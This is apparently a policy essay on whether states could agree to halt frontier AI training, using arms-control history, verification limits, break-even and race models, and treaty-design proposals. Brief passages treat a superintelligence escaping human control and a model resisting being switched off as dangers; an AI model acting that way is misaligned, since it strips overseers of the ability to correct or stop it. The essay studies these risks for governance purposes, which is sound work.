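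Spy satellites had also improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. But a 1971 American intelligence assessment attributed the greater ease of telling the rockets apart to differences in the rockets and their launch sites. A technology that is hard to inspect can also become easier to inspect, although in this case the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles rather than to help inspectors.

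### The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no inspectors. American officials thought their own intelligence agencies could detect a serious violation. Early satellites did few jobs, and spy satellites often followed a characteristic orbit over the poles. A 1966 American report on orbiting bombs concluded that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

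During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armies also began to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for communications and surveying. By Vaynman and Volpe's scoring, space technology had moved from the permissive zone to the dead zone.

The Soviet Union was testing anti-satellite weapons by the mid-1970s, and in 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban that each side could verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which was still in development. The Americans refused to restrict what they considered a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to check that the Shuttle would never attack a satellite. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might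 carry hidden weapons.

The talks had already stalled when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan wrecked relations between the two countries in December 1979. In June of that year, the same governments had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which were much easier to identify.

The Soviet Union tried again in the early 1980s. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. Letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft might reveal military secrets and harm civilian uses of space. Another round of talks failed later in the decade, but the two governments did not object to inspectors in general, since they agreed to detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991.

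The Reagan administration also had military reasons to refuse. In 1983 it announced a programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space, and a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted that work. The United States tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. A government that wants to keep a weapon may find it convenient to say that a ban could not be verified.

The Carter administration's internal records are more persuasive because the administration was seeking a ban. In August 1977, before the talks began, senior officials expected verification to be extremely difficult.

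Civilian value also mattered in the dispute over the shuttle, because exempting it would have made a ban hard to check, while including it would have deprived the United States of its main civilian spacecraft. When inspectors cannot tell a weapon from a civilian product, negotiators may have to restrict both to make a ban enforceable.

### Why AI might be in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and any sign of their purpose will be hidden in the software. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes that even limited access could expose unrelated military plans or commercial products.

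This is a forecast, separate from the 29 results. It applies the theory to AI in a few paragraphs, without the kind of case study the other technologies received. It could still be right, but it depends on the theory having categorized earlier technologies correctly.

### Chemical and biological weapons have the same scores

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology the same scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and integration is low in the military but high in the civilian economy. Yet they treat chemical weapons as a detection problem, which inspections can solve, and put biological weapons in the "dead zone". Both placements match what happened, since the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not.

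Eleven of the 29 episodes have different scores for military and civilian integration. The article places only one of those 11, chemical weapons, with the low-integration technologies.

The online appendix explains that the choice depended on whether military or commercial worries weighed more in the negotiations. Armed forces saw few risks in chemical inspections. Companies worried about their secrets, but governments already regulated chemical plants closely, and by the 1990s the technology was mature enough that a competitor would learn little of value. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries and strongly opposed inspections.

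That is a reasonable account of the two industries. But Vaynman and Volpe found out which worry mattered more by studying the negotiations, so the explanation is hard to use for predicting future ones.

It also fits the later biological talks better than the original treaty. Governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the appendix says the uses of biotechnology "exploded" in 1973, when scientists learned to modify genes. The appendix suggests another reason the United States accepted a treaty without inspectors: it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and thought the Soviet Union had little to gain by cheating.

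Moving chemical weapons to the dead zone would nearly eliminate the difference in agreement rates between low and high integration among hard-to-distinguish technologies. As currently classified, states reached agreements in three of the six episodes with low integration and one of the five with high integration. After the move, the figures would be two of five and two of six. All 18 episodes with easily distinguished technologies produced some kind of agreement. The data therefore provide good evidence that distinguishability affects whether states agree, but little evidence that integration does. The forecast that AI is in the dead zone depends on both.

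Chemical companies accepted inspectors despite their industry's enormous sales, so an industry's willingness to be inspected may depend more on the age and value of its secrets than on its size. AI companies are more like biotechnology companies than chemical manufacturers in this respect, because methods for training the best AI models are new and competitors would pay a great deal to learn them.

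### What the data leave out

The data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes components, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems and means of production. AI partly resembles these excluded technologies. It can pilot an armed drone, but it can also help an analyst sort satellite photographs or an engineer design a missile.

The appendix gives quick scores to 12 excluded technologies, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. Ten of them are hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe say that states have never agreed to limit such technologies, so including them would appear to strengthen the theory. They left them out partly to avoid this, since governments had little to gain from limiting electricity or the telegraph. The decision was fair, but it leaves little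 data on the technologies most like AI.

High-performance computers do not fit the pattern as well as the appendix suggests. CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement both covered their export, and Vaynman and Volpe count another export-control arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, as an agreement on drones. By the same standard, states did reach an agreement on computers, though it restricted only exports. They therefore cooperated on a technology that the appendix would place in the dead zone.

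### A halt would apply to every developer

The theory is about limits on military uses, where inspectors have to tell a military AI system from a civilian one. Under a halt they would not have to, because a training run above the permitted size would break the rules whether the developer was military or civilian. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have treated uranium mines the same way, regardless of what the uranium was for.

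Inspectors would instead have to distinguish training a more capable model from running an existing one. This may also be difficult, because the same chips can do both, but it is a different problem from the one Vaynman and Volpe scored.

Even if inspectors could reliably identify forbidden training, they might still learn secrets in a data centre, such as details of an unreleased model, a customer's business or work for a defence ministry. But AI would then have the same combination of features as warships, which are easy to distinguish but highly integrated. States have often reached agreements on such technologies by checking from a distance or restricting inspectors' access.

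This simpler rule requires civilian developers to stop as well. A ban on military AI alone would sacrifice little civilian value but would be very hard to inspect. A halt on all frontier training might be easier to inspect, but it gives up the civilian value of better models.

### Is cost or inspection the better explanation?

A simple inequality shows how the two obstacles combine. A government should accept an agreement if

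B > C + S + L.

B is what the country gains from everyone's restraint, minus any military advantage it gives up. C is the civilian value it loses by complying. S is the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn, and L is the expected loss if another country cheats without being caught. More inspection reduces L but increases S.

Suppose B is 100 and C is 30. Without inspectors, S is zero and L is 90, so C, S and L add up to 120. This exceeds B, so the government refuses. With intensive inspections, L falls to 10 but S rises to 80, so the total is still 120 and the government still refuses.

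It would accept if compliance cost civilians nothing, because the total would then be 90. It would also accept if better-designed inspections halved the harm from lost secrets, bringing the total to 80. When both obstacles are present, a failed negotiation doesn't show which one was responsible, since removing either might have been enough.

Either obstacle seems to be one that can be enough to prevent an agreement, judging by a few cases that come closer to isolating one of them. The Biological Weapons Convention did not require drug companies to give up any product, but its members still could not agree on inspections. Fossil fuels are the opposite case, because governments can estimate one another's emissions from fuel statistics and satellite data without learning many industrial secrets, yet they have not agreed to stop burning the fuels. Japan likewise refused to give up its reprocessing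 plant at Tokai, although other countries could easily have checked that it was closed.

The 29 episodes do not establish which obstacle usually matters more. Nearly all the agreements limited weapons and let the civilian industry continue, so the cost to civilians was generally low. Civilian integration is also closely related to civilian value, because restricting a technology with many cheap uses is expensive. Vaynman and Volpe move drones into the dead zone from 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial licence. By 2012 the existing export limits covered only 7% of drone systems, and governments agreed on no new limits. Either explanation fits this case, because inspection had become harder while the commercial market was also growing.

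If inspection, rather than civilian value, is the main obstacle to halting frontier AI, governments would reject even a halt with little economic cost unless they could check compliance without exposing other secrets. Shortening the halt from five years to one would help only a little, because inspectors would need much the same access while it lasted.

If cost is the main obstacle, even perfect inspections would not be enough to secure an agreement. Governments might accept a short halt but refuse a long one, and they would be more willing to halt as they came to see AI as more dangerous. The break-even formula gives the same pattern.

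Governments' public statements may not reveal which explanation is right, because it is easier to complain that a rival would cheat than to admit that a halt would hurt companies at home. Offering a government the inspection methods it had asked for would be a more informative test. If it still refused a halt, its real objection would probably be the civilian or military value it would lose.

Cost probably matters more for a halt than it did for most of the agreements Vaynman and Volpe studied, because a halt would stop a civilian activity.

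### Regulating behaviour instead

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use them rather than what they may own or build. Other countries can often see the effects of an attack even if they can't inspect the programme that made it possible.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them, so it needed no inspectors. The Protocol did not stop Iraq from using mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s.

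Governments have tried similar rules for newer technologies. The United States and China agreed in 2015 to curb the hacking of companies for trade secrets, and in 2021 UN members endorsed non-binding rules on cyberattacks by states. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Such tests scatter debris that other countries can track, so a violation would be hard to hide.

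A comparable rule for AI might forbid governments from using AI to attack power grids or letting it launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Companies could continue to train and sell better models, and inspectors would not have to enter data centres. Such a rule would probably reduce civilian benefits less than any other restraint on AI.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other countries can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an attack on a power grid, because engineers can repair the grid and governments can punish the attacker if they identify it. A rule against letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons is harder to rely on, because the first violation could be catastrophic.

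The approach is least suited to preventing a superintelligence from escaping human control, which is the danger that Scher and colleagues want a halt to avert. After an escape, there might be nobody able to respond. The threat of punishment also deters only deliberate acts, and a laboratory could lose control of a model by accident. To prevent a loss of control, governments would have to restrict training itself, which brings back the problems of cost and inspection.

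## Could an AI halt spare the civilian uses?

An agreement to stop frontier training would do less economic harm to civilians if it had broad exemptions. The nuclear and chemical treaties mostly leave civilian industry alone. An AI halt couldn't do so entirely, but it could still let companies run existing models, train smaller ones or build specialised systems under licence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow all three.

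| Carve-out | Civilian value that survives | Danger that remains | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing models in service | Nearly everything customers have now | Misuse, and help with forbidden AI research | That chips are running models, not training them |
| Training below a computing limit | Small new models and modest updates to old ones | Better methods could make a small run dangerous | The size of each run and the methods used |
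| Licensing specialised systems | Products such as self-driving cars and medical tools | Dangers within the system's own field | What the model can do, as well as its size |

### Existing models

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit. Under the draft, companies could keep selling these models and train each one further with up to 10²³ operations, which probably leaves room for routine updates. The draft could hardly have banned some of them, because their developers had already published the weights (the numerical settings needed to run a model) and nobody can recall every copy.

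Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre was running models and not training them. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data with one another when training a model than when running one, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips could serve customers but could not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the draft would make the owner switch the chips off, and customers could lose a permitted service because nobody knew how to inspect it.

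Reinforcement learning may make it harder to halt training while sparing civilian uses, because much of its computing goes into running the model on practice problems, which looks a lot like serving customers.

How much danger remains depends on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. More recent results weaken that judgement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's models now clearly outperform people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both are given the same limited time. On an open problem in AI safety, the models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given similar time achieved 23%. If a halt kept models like these in service, anyone trying to violate it could also use them as capable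 research assistants.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a stricter halt that covers deploying frontier systems as well as developing them. One drawback they list is that the benefits of AI would arrive more slowly.

### Small training runs

The computing limit leaves room for commercial work. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a company with 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident. The most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility is 16 H100s, which would take a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴.

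A developer planning a run between those two figures would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing power it would use. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they saw. A French company training a model for banks, for example, would have to show its code to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based.

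Inspectors would also need to add up the computing used in successive runs on the same model, because a company could otherwise split a forbidden run into smaller ones that are each permitted.

### Specialised systems

The draft's exemption for narrow systems covers medical technology, and an international body could approve training runs above the usual limit for activities it considers safe. This would protect some of the most popular promises of AI, including new drugs. It would do less for office workers and programmers, who mostly use general models. A model that reads medical scans and also discusses them with a doctor needs some general ability, so the international body would have to decide how much to allow.

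A narrow AI system is unlikely to escape human control, but it can be dangerous in its own field. The Institute for Progress cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes. Those viruses infected bacteria, not people, and the method could have medical uses, but a licence covering all of biology would be far too broad.

### When the danger is the product

The owner of a power reactor still has to extract plutonium and build a device to get a nuclear weapon. An army normally needs shells or other equipment to deliver a factory's phosgene. Inspectors can look for these further steps.

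Some AI abilities can be used for harm without a further step. A bank might pay for a model that finds flaws in its software so that its engineers can fix them, but a thief who gives the model the same software gets the same list. Commercial models are already getting better at this, and the Institute for Progress describes Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity capability.

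Automated AI research raises the same problem. Coding agents are among the most useful AI products, and an agent that can write and test a complicated program can also write and test the code that trains an AI model. A company that improved its agents for ordinary programmers would probably bring automated research closer, even unintentionally. If automated research triggered the halt, the halt would begin just as coding agents became most valuable.

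Inspectors applying the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion can judge a factory's purpose partly from the quantities it buys and sells. To judge the purpose of AI use, someone would have to read customers' requests, and an honest security engineer may type the same request as a criminal. AI companies already monitor their services for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete that monitoring is or whether it would keep working as models improve.

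Only some of the traits that make frontier AI dangerous also make it useful to customers. No customer wants a model that resists being switched off, and a supplier can train its models to refuse to discuss dangerous viruses without losing much business. It could also sell its best model for finding security flaws only to organisations it has vetted. But these measures would not help much with automated research, because the most likely users are the AI companies.

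### Stopping the training run instead

Governments can avoid judging each use of a stronger model by stopping the training run that would produce it. Legitimate users such as banks would then go without the model, as would thieves. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

This approach is a good answer to the inspection problem, but the bank still loses the better tool. The approach also works only if the halt begins early enough, because by the time evaluators confirm that a model can automate AI research, its developer has already trained it and is probably using it.

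Governments could set the trigger for a halt lower, at an ability that usually appears before the dangerous one. Safer models would stay in service, but governments would have to give up future products on weaker evidence of danger.

The Institute for Progress proposes a narrower restriction. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and give companies that cross a set threshold incentives to move computing and staff to customers, new applications or safety work. Coding agents would stay on sale, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This would preserve more civilian value than a halt, but somebody would have to check what a company's own agents were working on, and customers might use the same agents for the restricted research.

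### The price of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would back the computing limit with restrictions on research. They would forbid work on better ways to train general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

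The ban would have to be very effective. Even if it cut the yearly efficiency gain from the historical factor of 3 to 1.5, a model that needs ten times the permitted computing today would come within the limit in less than six years, but the drafters may want to wait decades. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

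To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so this might be feasible for the best-known people. Covering the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences would be much harder.

The research ban would also hurt existing customers. More efficient chips would make today's models cheaper to run, but the draft forbids companies to design them because they would also make a secret data centre easier to hide.

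Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and surrenders the American lead. They also accept some risk of leaked secrets and of abuse by authoritarian governments. Someone who thinks superintelligence is less dangerous than they do could reasonably think the plan gives up too much. In the simple break-even calculation, a 30-year halt isn't worthwhile even at a 50% risk, but that calculation ignores everything people value other than better AI.

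### How a halt would end

The draft has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to relax its limits. Finke looked for a better arrangement in earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, ozone and climate. Most run for a fixed period or indefinitely, and let members leave after giving notice. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, was to last 15 years, and the parties could then agree to extend it by five.

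The closest model is the Vienna Convention of 1985. Its members did not know enough to agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals, so they agreed to study the problem, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke would impose limits on AI at once and postpone only the decision about how to relax them.

Finke recommends that the limits last five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

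Good conditions for resuming development would be difficult to write, partly because companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording without making AI any safer. Finke describes a private test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the private test would have let development resume too early.

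A fixed period is easier on investors than an indefinite halt because they can plan for the restart. It also gives companies a reason to stockpile chips towards the end and to lobby against an extension. The halt would lapse after five years unless the members agreed to continue it, so supporters of a longer halt would have to persuade them again.

Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. Developers expect to need at least a year to build the largest new data centres, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four months. Members would need to be free to respond within that time.

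Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. They worry more about a member leaving to race than about an outsider racing. A four-month notice period would help members respond to an outsider, but it would also let a member that left to race start training just as soon. A government that expects its companies to need AI chips whatever happens would probably refuse the 12-month rule, because leaving would also mean losing much of the civilian industry.

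### Why the halt gets harder to keep

If AI services kept running during a halt, companies would go on installing chips to serve customers, and someone who broke the agreement could use those chips for training. Gan models this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

In the model, two countries stop developing stronger AI while one is six months ahead. Finke cites a similar estimate of the current gap, with Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. The follower then cheats, and each month it gains whatever its own research adds, plus 10.6% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader's work. Gan calculates how long the follower needs to match the leader, whose models have not changed.

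At the start of the halt, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so it must rely more on its own research, which is slow early in the halt. In Gan's model, computing keeps doubling every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much computing and can do research four times as fast. It can then catch up in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries is the same.

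A follower with as much computing as the leader would be quicker still. If it learned nothing from the leader, and cheated d months into the halt, its catch-up time in months would be

12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12)).

The 0.293 represents the six-month lag. The table gives both cases, with the monitoring that Gan's baseline would need.

| Months into the halt | Catch-up time, baseline | Catch-up time, equal computing | Detections needed per month, baseline |
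|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.7 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a simple model of inspections. If inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, the chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the gains and losses that Gan assigns to each country, cheating stops being attractive once that chance reaches 32%. As the catch-up time shortens, inspectors must find programmes faster to keep the chance that high.

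Better monitoring costs more, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for more than 0.056 detections a month. The agreement therefore becomes unworkable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. These durations are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs without data. Gan also counts being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In the baseline, a leader that waited out a three-year halt while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level first.

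Computing could hardly grow that fast throughout a long halt. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. If computing kept doubling every six months and chips did not get cheaper, yearly spending would have to reach about $16 trillion in 2028. Slower growth would delay the problem, but the catch-up time would still fall as long as computing grew at all.

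### Comparison with nuclear breakout

The 2015 nuclear deal addressed a similar problem in Iran. American officials had estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The deal limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which lengthened that time to about a year.

Doubling the number of centrifuges roughly halves the time needed to enrich a given amount of uranium. In Gan's baseline, halving the catch-up time takes 16 times as much computing, so each extra AI chip matters less than each extra centrifuge. But a country can expand nuclear power without its own centrifuges by buying fuel abroad, whereas AI services can't expand much without more chips, most of which could also train models.

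Inspectors also know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much more training it would take to get from today's models to a superintelligence. Gan therefore measures only how long the follower needs to match the leader. Building something catastrophic may take more or less time than that.

An AI agreement could cap chips as the Iran deal capped centrifuges. Scher and colleagues would allow a yearly limit on chip production that leaves room to replace old chips and expand modestly. If total computing stayed constant, the catch-up time would stop falling. But Iran had little commercial need for more centrifuges, whereas AI customers want more computing. If Gan's growth rate were right, after two years under such a cap these customers would have a sixteenth of the computing they would have had without it.

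The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes letting computing grow but making the growth reversible. According to Rodriguez and Cox in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, chips installed after the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed, for instance by switches that the rival country controls. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. A country would then gain much less by cheating, but its hospitals and companies might depend on machines that a foreign government could disable in a crisis.

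Chips that can only run models, not train them, would be better. Rodriguez and Cox call for companies to develop kits that convert existing chips into this kind. If the conversion were hard to undo, customers could buy as much computing as they wanted without shortening the catch-up time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip controls of this general kind would take two to five years to develop, though rougher versions might be ready in months.

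Hidden chips would remain a problem. *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% might be scattered and hard to combine, but it isn't negligible. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing would produce.

### Sharing AI with countries that give up training

An AI agreement could offer models and computing power to countries that forgo frontier training, as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry in its member states, and suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications.

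Scher and colleagues rely more on excluding non-members. Members could normally buy AI chips for monitored data centres, but sellers would have to refuse almost everyone else. This would give countries that import their chips a strong incentive to join, and it would cost suppliers nothing as long as most customers joined.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more generous arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would train a frontier model together. Licensed organisations in the participating countries could adapt the model and sell access to it, and could later receive the chips used to train it. One argument for sharing beyond this group is that everyone bears some of the risk of AI and should therefore share the benefits. But frontier training would continue under this plan. During a full halt, the partners could share only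 existing models, which would lose their appeal if customers had expected better ones.

The form of the help matters as much as the amount. Sending chips shortens the recipient's breakout time, and a country that receives a model's weights can keep them even if it later leaves the agreement. Selling access over the internet avoids both problems. Nuclear suppliers similarly sold reactors and fuel but guarded enrichment technology. But some governments will dislike depending on a foreign supplier, which was one of Iran's reasons for enriching its own uranium.

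Countries also differ in what they would give up under a halt. Most have no prospect of training a frontier model, so reliable access to existing ones would be a good deal for them. Mid-sized economies might expect more. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other countries could probably train frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computing, although keeping up with the leaders would take much more investment. These countries would want compensation for abandoning that option, or at least a say in when training resumes.

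Sharing AI services would do little to persuade the United States or China to join a halt, because they already have the best models. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has a record of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and expects AI regulation to put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage. Suppliers could partly address this worry by cutting off any member that refused inspections, but the threat would be weak against China, which makes its own chips and models. Each country would benefit from a halt mainly through the other's restraint, so access to AI services could not replace the inspections needed to confirm it.

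## Why might companies and governments reject a halt that would benefit them all?

A halt could fail even if it would leave every AI company and every country better off, because each might do even better by carrying on while the others stopped. Voters who benefit from AI might also turn against a government that enforced a halt.

### Would the people who benefit from AI block a halt?

Koonin expects restraint to fail at home even if governments manage to sign a treaty. He predicts opposition to a halt would come from oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers rather than defence contractors and weapons scientists. He thinks these groups are too broad and vocal for any administration to resist indefinitely, and they would be defending benefits that have already begun to arrive, such as faster drug discovery and better weather forecasts.

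His contrast with nuclear restraint is too simple because he treats restraint mainly as giving up a weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had to satisfy West German reactor makers and governments that wanted nuclear electricity. Negotiators promised them civilian technology and limited what inspectors could see. These concessions reduced civilian opposition, which helped make restraint politically easier.

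On balance, this correction strengthens Koonin's conclusion. A halt on frontier training can't include the same concession to AI companies, because it forbids the next product they want to sell.

Koonin is less convincing about who would lose from a halt, because he writes as if limits on AI development would take away better cancer diagnosis. An oncologist whose hospital already uses AI to read scans could keep using it during a halt, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also exempt new specialised medical systems. The oncologist would lose only the improvements that need a more capable general model, and may never know what those would have been. Far fewer people have an obvious stake in the next model than in existing ones. They are mostly the companies that train it, their investors and their suppliers.

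Small groups with a lot at stake usually lobby harder than large groups with a little at stake, which is how Koonin explains the failures of climate policy. The same reasoning suggests that a few companies would lead the opposition to an AI halt. They would be formidable, but a government can negotiate with a few companies or compensate them, which it could hardly do with everyone who might benefit from better AI.

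Koonin's own proposals avoid the problem by leaving most civilian uses alone. He would limit international agreements to dangers such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on nuclear command systems, where civilians have little to give up. He therefore prefers the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, goes much further. He wants the United States and China to move rapidly to a détente built on AI arms control.

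### Do voters want AI to slow down?

Americans seem less protective of AI than Koonin's argument requires. In January, Amodei said the public was very concerned about AI's risks, more than policymakers were, and that he thought a backlash was developing.

Much of that backlash targeted data centres. Some opponents complained about the centres' water use and wanted to ban them, but Amodei thought a ban would not address the real dangers.

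Koonin replied in June that the American public objects to AI's energy needs and to its use in hiring, policing and the media, but not to the United States leading its development. Hostility to data centres fits this fairly well, since someone who fears a higher electricity bill may not mind the same data centre in another state.

Koonin has more trouble explaining the fear of losing work. He treats it as an objection to how employers use AI, but someone who expects the next model to replace them has good reason to oppose training it. But people can worry about AI without losing money, and their support for a halt might fall if it lowered share prices.

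In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, unlike Koonin, regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, cheaper electricity would not win the opponents over. He also thinks the wider backlash has helped make policymakers unusually open to acting on AI. Blocking data centres could restrict training whatever the opponents intended, although a company can often build elsewhere.

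Koonin adds that people worried about bias and accountability should want the United States to stay ahead, because American courts and protesters have no influence over foreign developers. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but it does not apply to a halt that other countries also observe, since nobody would then take over the lead.

People in much of Asia are generally more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. Public opinion might therefore push an American government towards a halt while giving Asian governments less reason to join it.

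### Three companies and one prize

Companies might race even if they all knew how dangerous it was. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three equal companies during a dangerous period of development, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

**Speed.** Each company chooses what share of its computing to spend on research into stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research and customers get the rest. If a company spends x% of its computing on research, it takes this many months to get through the period:

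12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)).

At 50% the period lasts 18 months, and at 25% about 22.

Gan again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three companies spend 50% on research. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each advance. Each company contributes a third of the danger, but a catastrophe at any one ruins all three.

If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a valuable business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

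Suppose one company is deciding whether to take an extra month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. By delaying alone, it also removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together. It will therefore accept the extra month only if a month's delay by all three would lower the accumulated hazard by at least

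3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

Under a common rule for all three companies, nobody falls behind, so the 2.5% loss from falling behind disappears, and the companies together take all of the danger into account. They should accept another month of delay whenever it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company requires.

| Case | Computing spent on research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
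|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race in which each company counts all the danger it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unrestricted common rule comes close to a halt. The companies would choose it for their joint benefit alone, but they would not keep to it voluntarily. If each surviving business is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth $300 billion, Gan's formulas give these expected values for one company, in billions of dollars.

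| | The other two follow the common rule | The other two race |
|---|---|---|
| **This company follows the rule** | 158 | 34 |
| **This company races** | 224 | 48 |

Each company does more than three times as well when all three follow the rule as when all three race. But each company still does better by racing, whatever the other two do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applies the term to AI labs.

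One company's restraint influences the others a little. Gan calculates that if one company follows the slow rule alone, its rivals cut the share of their computing spent on research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a rule for everyone would achieve.

### How much of the danger comes from commercial rivalry?

Racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 75%. Gan attributes this increase partly to the contest for the prize and partly to each company's neglect of the danger it creates for the others.

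Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If companies first count all the danger they cause, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order in which Gan removes the causes matters because their effects multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger triples the weight it gives to winning relative to the danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%.

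These percentages come from scenarios whose inputs nobody has measured. Gan set the strength of the contest at a level where the companies would choose to spend 50% on research, so we can't conclude from the model that commercial rivalry is why real companies move fast. Those companies may think the danger is small, or their governments may want a military lead.

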